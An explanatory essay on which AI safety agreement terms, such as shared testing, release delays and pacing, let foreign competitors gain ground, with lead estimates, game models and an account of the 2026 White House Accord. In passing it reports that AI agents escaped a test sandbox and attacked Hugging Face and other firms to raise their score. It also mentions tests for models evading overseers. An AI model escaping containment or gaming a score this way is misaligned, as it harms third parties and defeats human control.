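# Which terms of an AI safety agreement let foreign competitors gain ground

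## What does it mean for a foreign competitor to free-ride on a safety agreement?

An AI safety agreement is a set of rules that companies or governments accept to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, mainly deliberate misuse and the loss of human control. Most of the agreements and proposals of 2025 and 2026 concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. Companies and governments that accept the terms are signatories, and competitors that have not accepted them are outsiders. The outsiders in this debate are mostly foreign and mostly Chinese.

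The usual objection is that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers would have no reason to wait. President Donald Trump made a version of this argument on September 13, 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a piece for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that remark alongside the views of Chinese experts, who see the whole American argument about slowing down as another way to contain China.

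It is harder to say what Chinese developers would do. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on December 2, 2026 that "development is paramount". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the campaign group MIRI, collects friendlier statements, including a 2025 speech in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries". Ding is much more senior than Gao, but he offered talks on rules under the United Nations, which falls far short of offering to hold back China's AI development.

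### The parties and the terms

The main American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, mostly keep their best models closed, so customers use them over the internet without getting a copy. Several leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the company described as the largest open model in the world. DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish open-weight models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the best American ones, partly because of a shortage of computing power.

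Governments are parties too. The US government can require, permit or obstruct a term, and it controls the export of advanced chips. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), the Chinese government has spent the year building its own governance body and betting on open models.

The terms that signatories might accept fall into five kinds:

- Shared testing, in which signatories check their models for dangerous abilities by the same methods.
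- Incident sharing, in which they tell one another about accidents, attacks and newly found weaknesses.
- Capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.
- Release timing, which settles when a finished model may go to customers or the public.
- Limits on pace, or pacing, which means deliberately running frontier development below its greatest possible speed.

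People often assume that testing and incident sharing burden signatories little and that limits on pace burden them most. Agreements so far have been consistent with that assumption. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but, as the economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets no limit on speed.

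### How the question became urgent

In 2026 the dispute became practical, largely because AI had begun to speed up AI research. At its extreme, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. On June 4, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI made a more alarming disclosure, which Axios dates to July 21: agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken out of the sealed system they ran in and attacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly others to raise their score. In early September members of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify.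 Within the same few days, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" and then a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with its aim within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Trump made his remark about winning the day after the essay was published.

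*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by AI company employees, appeared on July 28, between the July breach and the September essay. It soon had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later saw 1,324. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior people at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They conceded the free-rider objection, writing that companies and countries alike face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

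The petition's signers agreed less than the length of the list suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered having a plan better than panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. The petition is therefore good evidence that people at rival companies see the same problem, but weak evidence that they agree on a solution.

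### Two senses of free-riding

A foreign competitor outside a safety agreement free-rides when it gains from the agreement without bearing its burdens. The term covers two different kinds of gain, which people often confuse.

In economics, a free-rider enjoys a shared benefit without helping to provide it, like a ship owner who steers by a lighthouse that other owners fund. A lower risk of catastrophe is a shared benefit because no country can keep it inside its borders. Published safety methods are another. Free-riding also has a different, competitive sense, in which an outsider gains ground while signatories hold back.

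*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models both gains in one small game. Two countries each choose to pause frontier development or to advance. The numbers below are what one country gets, before any spending on inspections.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The entries come from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what comes afterwards is worth 4, which the countries split evenly unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while a country in a race gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. In this prisoner's dilemma, advancing gives each country a higher payoff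 whatever its rival does, so both advance and get 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

The outsider is the country in the bottom left cell, and its gain of 2.2 over a race can be split between the two senses of free-riding. If only the risk fell, from 40% to 20%, with control still evenly divided, the outsider would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 on safety alone. The remaining 1.6 of its gain comes from taking all the control. Counting control first gives 1.2 for control and 1.0 for safety, so the proportions depend on the order. The country that paused gets the same fall in risk and saves some money, but it drops to 0.6 because it has lost its share of control. Gan acknowledges that no evidence fixes the values of survival and control. The important point is the structure, in which the outsider's safety gain takes nothing from the signatory, while its competitive gain comes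 out of the signatory's share of control.

The safety gain can be very large. Gan also simulates a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both countries race through it, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. If only the leader pauses for a year and does safety research meanwhile, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause, it falls to 27%. These figures come from a scenario with grim assumptions and are not forecasts. In this scenario, the follower free-rides by getting nearly all the safety benefit of a year's pause without pausing itself.

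Signatories have reason to welcome some free-riding, because a careless rival endangers everyone and copying their safety methods makes it less dangerous. The 29% figure assumes that danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even if both countries pause for two years, because the follower's program still runs to its end and Gan assumes that the follower learns safety at half the leader's rate. When Gan instead has the follower match the leader's safety research during a three-year mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%.

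A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so sharing safety methods may help competitors gain some ground. Losing ground to competitors can also reduce safety. In the simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the ceiling slows the leader late, when models are most dangerous, and with the follower racing alongside, the world's chance of a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

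### Time, knowledge and customers

An outsider gains ground in three ways. The most obvious is by continuing to work while signatories test, wait or train more slowly. This shortens the signatories' lead, meaning the time the outsider would need to reach their present level of capability.

The second way to free-ride is through knowledge. Outsiders read published research, and they would be at least as interested in leaked test methods or reports of security holes. They can also copy the product itself through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy much of its ability cheaply. The Decoder summarizes Anthropic's charge that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fake accounts to collect such outputs. Beijing calls accusations of this kind "groundless". Distillation works on any model that is on sale, with or without an agreement, so it counts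 against a particular term only to the extent that the term makes copying easier.

In Gan's model, the follower's speed is $a + \delta G$, where $a$ is the progress it makes by its own research, $G$ is the gap between it and the leader, and $\delta$ is the share of that gap it closes each month by absorbing the leader's knowledge. With Gan's numbers, absorbed knowledge supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stopped, Chinese developers might not choose to wait, but they would slow down anyway because they would have less left to absorb as the gap closed. How much they would slow depends on the 81% figure, which Gan derives from assumed lags and no one has measured.

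The speed at which knowledge spreads also supports an argument against sacrificing safety rules to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that such a short-lived lead isn't worth giving up permanent safety. This is persuasive if AI competition goes on indefinitely, but much less so to someone who expects a few months' advantage at the right moment to settle the matter, as people who say "whoever wins AI wins" seem to.

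The third route is through customers. A buyer who cannot get a signatory's newest model, or who gets a restricted version, can go to an outsider. Open-weight models make switching easy because buyers can run them on their own machines and nobody can take them back. Signatories that lose customers have less revenue to pay for chips and researchers, so they can also lose ground at the frontier. Gan's expression does not include this effect. An outsider could win many customers while its best model got no closer to the leader's.

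### A company's position and a country's

National position is how a country's AI models, computing power and use of AI compare with those of rival countries. A country can gain in one of these without gaining in the others. In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic hopes for a democratic lead in "model intelligence, adoption, and global distribution". China's "AI Plus" initiative aims at adoption, putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. The gap is far larger in computing power than in models. Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total capacity in 2026, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites.

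A safety term can badly hurt one company without helping foreign competitors. Suppose an incident report exposes a flaw in one American company's model and its customers move to another American company. The first company loses business, but that business stays in the country. The same goes for a pause at a single laboratory, as long as a domestic rival of similar strength carries on. When an executive warns that a safety term would destroy the firm's competitiveness, the relevant question is whether its customers would go to domestic or foreign rivals. People can also make the reverse mistake of treating competition between countries like competition between companies. Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, complained at a Hong Kong forum that Silicon Valley habits had led Washington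 to expect one country to squash others as one company squashes its competitors.

Gan's two papers show that a safety rule can preserve each company's position within its industry while the country loses its lead over a foreign rival. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, three of them race through the takeoff in 18 months, each hoping to arrive first. A common rule on research would stretch that to 69 months by cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%. Each company's chance of the commercial prize would stay the same, since all would arrive together. Full and immediate publication of research findings would slow them to the same pace, because no laboratory could get ahead, but the findings would also reach foreign rivals. With a foreign follower in the model, Gan finds that a country that held its companies to the 0.06% share would lose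 its lead after about 13.6 months.

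## How can the ground a term gives up be estimated?

Amodei's essay on pacing contains a rough rule for how far a safety agreement can go. He argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, because slowing any more could let the Chinese projects pull ahead. On this view, safety terms use up part of the lead. *The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter post, quotes the rule and objects that people who talk about the lead rarely say what it consists of. The objection is fair, but an estimate should still start with the size of the lead, which several organisations have tried to measure.

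### The gap in months

To measure the gap in time, evaluators usually take the best Chinese model, find the American model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many measurements of ability into one score. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

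A later comparison by Epoch AI found a shorter lag, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comes close to measuring the same gap.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's method comes from school testing, where examiners use the same set of answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. A model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

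$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

so it succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescaled ability so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's nearest equal was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

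In July CAISI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, a stronger Chinese model that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag six months.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI included private tests, which outsiders cannot study, and V4 Pro did worse on those. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Public tests can leak into training data, and some are now too easy to separate the best models. Both models scored above 90% on all three mathematics competitions.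 CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, which reduces the concern that it picked tests that favor American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on private tests and by four to six on public ones.

The gap also depends on the skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks against a simulated company network. The institute trusts the second figure less because it has only a few such networks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

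When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the American lead seemed to vanish for about a week. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The British and American institutes then tested K3's hacking skills together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's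 own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a possible gap of up to nine months.

Some of the most quoted estimates of the gap are percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had nearly closed, and Business Today (2026) gives the figure behind this as 2.7% in March. Converting a percentage gap in test scores into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and even then the conversion is rough. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since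 September 2024. At that rate, open-weight models would need seven months to make up the eight points they were behind, but Epoch's direct count of the lag was four months. The difference may arise because the frontier sped up in 2026 or because it moves in jumps.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months in the spring of 2026, excluding Mythos, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. One participant replied that if the worry is AI that improves itself, the relevant comparison is between the best models inside each laboratory. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between public models understates the American lead.

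Months are still the most useful unit for comparing safety terms, and four to eight months is a fair reading of the 2026 measurements. People who want a wider margin can use three to 12 months, a range that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) takes from a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Leading in what?

Bauschard asks of any claimed lead: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" In his example, the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while China has its systems in more vehicles, schools and hospitals. He argues that a difference matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American infrastructure with AI, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage however the two countries ranked on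 general ability. He would also want to know whether the advantage holds outside the test, whether its owner can use it at scale, and whether the next release will erase it.

A single estimate of the American lead in months hides differences between skills, as the Kimi K3 results show. In July, American companies had a clear lead in hacking but, by one popular measure, none in front-end coding. An agreement that slowed work on hacking skills would reduce an existing lead, while one that delayed a website-building tool would hold back a product in a market where Chinese developers had already caught up.

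Anthropic's *2028* (2026), its May paper on competition with China, is broader than Bauschard's criticism of Amodei might suggest. It adds political stability as a fourth front alongside models, adoption and distribution, and ranks models first. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, and warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line.

How much a lost month matters depends on whether the first country to develop advanced AI gains a lasting advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander points out that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race and got rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is similar, losing a six-month lead costs some companies some sales. A commenter on the blog argued instead that the first country to have AI do its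 research could end up decades ahead in every technology. But Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might push Beijing to act while it still could.

### A worked example

Suppose the signatories lead by six months and both sides advance at speed 1, meaning each makes a month's worth of progress every month. These inputs are illustrative. Six months is the middle of the range above, and no real developer advances at a constant speed.

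Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of foreign competitors and agree to wait 30 days before releasing each finished model, but keep developing the next one in the meantime. Their lead in released models falls to five months, while their lead inside the laboratories remains six. Each later model also comes out a month late, but the delays do not add up because work on each model starts on time. The public lead therefore stays at five months for as long as the rule is in force.

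If the signatories agree to develop at a fraction $s$ of full speed while outsiders continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by $1 - s$ months every month. A six-month lead would last 30 months at $s = 0.8$, 12 months at half speed and six months at a full stop.

That assumes the outsider does all its own work. If it gets a share $k$ of its speed by copying the leaders, that share should slow when the leaders do. The outsider's speed becomes

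$$(1 - k) + ks$$

and the lead shrinks each month by the difference between this and $s$, which comes to $(1 - k)(1 - s)$. With $k = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, that is a quarter of a month, so the lead lasts 24 months instead of 12. The table gives the number of months until a six-month lead is gone.

| Signatories' speed | No copying ($k = 0$) | Half from copying ($k = 0.5$) | Mostly copying ($k = 0.8$) |
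|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 0 (full stop) | 6 | 12 | 30 |

Copying matters more here than the exact size of the gap. Assuming a lead of eight months instead of four doubles every number in the table, while moving from the left column to the right multiplies it by five. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) in effect makes the same argument. To work out what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, it divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from America. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, bought training environments, espionage and returning researchers. Not all of these belong in $k$, because a smuggled chip keeps working at full speed whatever American laboratories do, while distillation yields less when American models stop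 improving.

The formula favors the signatories by assuming that copying slows as soon as the leaders do, when an outsider could spend months absorbing what the leaders already know. Gan's expression for the follower's speed, $a + \delta G$, allows for this because copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Suppose that half of the outsider's speed comes from copying when the gap is six months, so that copying closes a twelfth of the gap each month. If the signatories stop completely, their lead is gone in a little over eight months, compared with 12 in the table. If they run at 0.8, the lead falls to 3.6 months and stays there, because the outsider has less left to copy and also slows to 0.8.

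### One-off and growing losses

The 30-day wait causes a one-time loss that stays fixed as long as the term stays the same. The limit on pace, at least in its simple version, causes a loss that grows every month it is in force. The two are hard to compare without saying how long the agreement will last. With no copying, running at 0.8 of full pace loses less ground than the 30-day wait until five months have passed, when the losses are equal. After a year, the limit on pace has lost 2.4 months.

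A term's name doesn't settle whether the loss it causes is one-off or keeps growing. If a developer has to stop work for those 30 days, perhaps because it may not start on the next model until regulators clear the last one, the waits add up. A company that finishes two models a year would then be idle for one month in every six, so it would work at five-sixths speed and lose a six-month lead in 36 months. Conversely, under Gan's version of copying, a mild limit on pace causes a one-off loss of 2.4 months. For any term, it therefore matters whether signatories can keep working at full speed while they comply.

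How much of a lead signatories can give up also depends on decisions outside the agreement. Anthropic's paper estimates that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With that lead, signatories could develop AI at half speed for two to four years before an outsider that copied nothing caught up.

### Alexander's estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of safety rules is Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He starts with computing power, of which the United States had about ten times as much as China, and takes this to be worth a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of complying with the rules safety advocates were asking for, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers,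 test their models for the ability to cause mass casualties and report bad results to the government.

Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do safety tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth. People at AI laboratories told him that the main burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested adding 1% instead. Alexander adds another 1% for the next round of demands, which are outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would raise the cost by 2%, so American developers who could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

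Alexander does not convert this into time, but his figures allow it. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, a 2% rise in costs loses three to six days. The loss happens only once, because the ratio stays at 9.8 while the rules stay the same. Even if development ran 2% slower every month, a six-month lead would last 25 years.

He also considers the case where his estimate is ten times too low, so that each rule adds 10% to the cost of training, and there are ten such rules. That would double the cost and halve the American advantage. On the same conversion, the US would lose about four to seven months, as much as the whole gap that evaluators measured in 2026. So his conclusion holds for the light rules he priced but not for every collection of rules that might follow. He may also assume too large a lead to begin with. His figure of one to two years is longer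 than the 2026 measurements, perhaps because Chinese companies can make up for scarce computing power with distillation and talent, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses.

Alexander also calculates that selling China advanced chips would cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold, which he converts to a loss of eight months or more. He notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support the sales. He also thinks that rules on the use of AI could do more harm than rules on its development. Colorado's 2024 AI law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess its effects every year, which could put small organisations off using it at all. If so, the United States would lose ground in adoption even though the gap between American and Chinese models would not change.

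Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and if Chinese spies cannot steal a model, Chinese developers have one less source to copy from. If security rules slowed outsiders by 2% and the other rules slowed signatories by 2%, the lead would not change.

Most of the objections concern the cost of the larger demands. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that outside audits and location checks would cost far more than another 1%, because companies would have to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. In the comments on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, readers argued over whether compliance work would drive talented researchers away. One doubted that most researchers would want to do much of this work, and another answered that testing models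 for dangerous abilities is close to ordinary research, which people are generally happy to do. Neither gave figures, but a rule that drove away a laboratory's best people could slow it by much more than the rule's share of the budget.

The most damaging objection to Alexander's arithmetic is that it omits a cap on training runs at the size of the last generation of frontier models. A commenter pointed out that safety advocates often ask for such a cap, and that it becomes more burdensome as companies install more chips. In the worked example, $s$ would fall every year, so the signatories would lose ground faster the longer they kept to the agreement. Another commenter classed these caps as "heavy" rules, which make little sense without an international agreement. The same commenter classed the rules whose effects Alexander estimated as "light", meaning that a country can adopt them alone.

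## What do shared testing protocols give away?

Testing was the easiest safety cost for Alexander to estimate, at $25 million a year for a large company. That sum covers running the tests. A signatory can also lose time while a finished model waits for test results, and it can give away knowledge if outsiders learn from the tests or the people who run them.

### What a shared protocol contains

A testing protocol is an agreed procedure for finding out whether a model is dangerous. Signatories would start with the same test sets for every company's models. Biological tests measure how much a model could help someone make or spread a disease. Cyber tests, such as the simulated network attack that the British and American institutes set for Kimi K3, measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Loss-of-control tests check whether a model can evade the people who run it, for example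 by hiding what it is doing.

Signatories would also have to agree on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model that seems harmless when asked a plain question may prove much more capable with tools, more attempts or a better prompt. For example, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. If one company's testers know such tricks and another's do not, their scores aren't comparable even when the questions are identical.

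The remaining parts are a common form of report and outside checkers who can confirm that a company ran the tests properly. Both depend on the earlier parts, since nobody can compare reports on different tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a blueprint for federal rules, which lists severe-risk tests, comparable reports and outside audits as obligations but leaves out the earlier steps they all rely on.

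### The White House Accord

The main testing agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. It is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages, one of them for signatures. The companies commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

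- Internal controls, with which each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into outside systems.
- An internal check, in which a team at the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside audit, in which an independent auditor or evaluator judges whether the controls work.
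- Board oversight, in which an independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fullest account of the accord's text, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), mentions no clause on release dates or development speed. The closest term to a limit on speed is the duty to fix any problem that the checks find. Fixing a serious problem could take months, but the companies did not promise to hold a model back in the meantime or to finish an audit before a release.

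The Accord also lacks most of what would make it a shared protocol. Each company runs its own controls and chooses its own auditor, with no common test set, elicitation method or report format. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so common tests may follow. For now, Google and Meta could each pass their own audits without anyone being able to tell whose models were safer.

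*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's measures, and that leading laboratories already had similar internal controls, which did not always work. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though the signatories accept that it may make sense to write the measures into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

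### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further than the Accord by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting access to a developer's work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave a team from METR access like an employee's in October. Anthropic says it did this because the public should be able to hold it to account, but some of the evidence, if published, would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as how it trains its models. METR's staff can see that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

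Six METR employees now work at Anthropic on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This power protects trade secrets from domestic and foreign competitors, but it also lets the company being evaluated decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

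OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot program for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and periods for responsible disclosure before publication. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access. Many safety researchers told reporters that the pilot fell far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of groups and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord. If it does, a company can meet the Accord's standard while giving outsiders much less access than Anthropic gives METR.

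### Staff, computing time and days

Embedded evaluation costs more than Alexander allowed. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's minimum share averages $200 million a year, eight times Alexander's figure for a large company's testing. That is still only 0.8% of $25 billion, the low end of his range for training GPT-6. Using the conversion that turned his 2% into three to six days, it amounts to a one-time loss of one to three days of lead. Government testers cost less, and taxpayers pay for them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

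Skilled auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. METR is evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups have comparable experience. If all the Accord's signatories wanted auditors of that quality at the same time, some would have to wait or accept a weaker audit. Drawing out a model's full ability also requires running it many times on long tasks, using chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Companies seldom publish how much computing time this takes.

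There are also few public figures on how long testing before release takes, and the Accord sets no minimum. The delay depends less on the length of the tests than on how much testing can happen before the model is finished. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of tests takes four weeks. If testers can spend three of those weeks on earlier versions while training continues, the release slips by one week, which cuts a six-month lead in released models to about five and three-quarter months. If they have to start after training ends, the release slips by four weeks, almost as much as under a 30-day waiting rule. Either way, the company loses this time only once, provided that it keeps working on the next model.

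Some tests have to come last, because a test of an earlier version may miss abilities the model gains late in training or changes to its safeguards, which developers often make at the end. A failed test adds more delay than a passed one, because the developer has to fix the problem and test again. A government review before release, like the voluntary one described in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), can add further delay.

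Testing only at the end is also a poor way to find dangers. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside a company long before customers get it. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone can examine. Apollo Research has an interest in the matter, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and OpenAI later chose it as one, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument. Embedded evaluators work alongside a company's engineers and can do more of their testing during training, so they may delay a release by fewer days than testers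 who arrive at the end. However, the company has to let them see much more.

### What outsiders could learn

Part of what competitors could learn comes from the tests themselves. Anyone who has a method for drawing out a model's dangerous ability can use it to obtain that ability, and many elicitation techniques also improve a model's ordinary work. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now build the "think step by step" instruction into their reasoning models. A developer who wants a model to be good at hacking can also use a good test to measure progress. If the questions leak, an outsider could train its model on them and get a misleadingly good safety result.

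The other danger is that giving testers access to an unreleased model, or the system that runs it, gives spies more people to recruit and more machines to attack. Six evaluators working on Anthropic's own equipment add little to the risk its staff already pose. The risk would be much greater if governments that distrust each other tested models together, since each would give the other's experts access to systems they might copy or sabotage.

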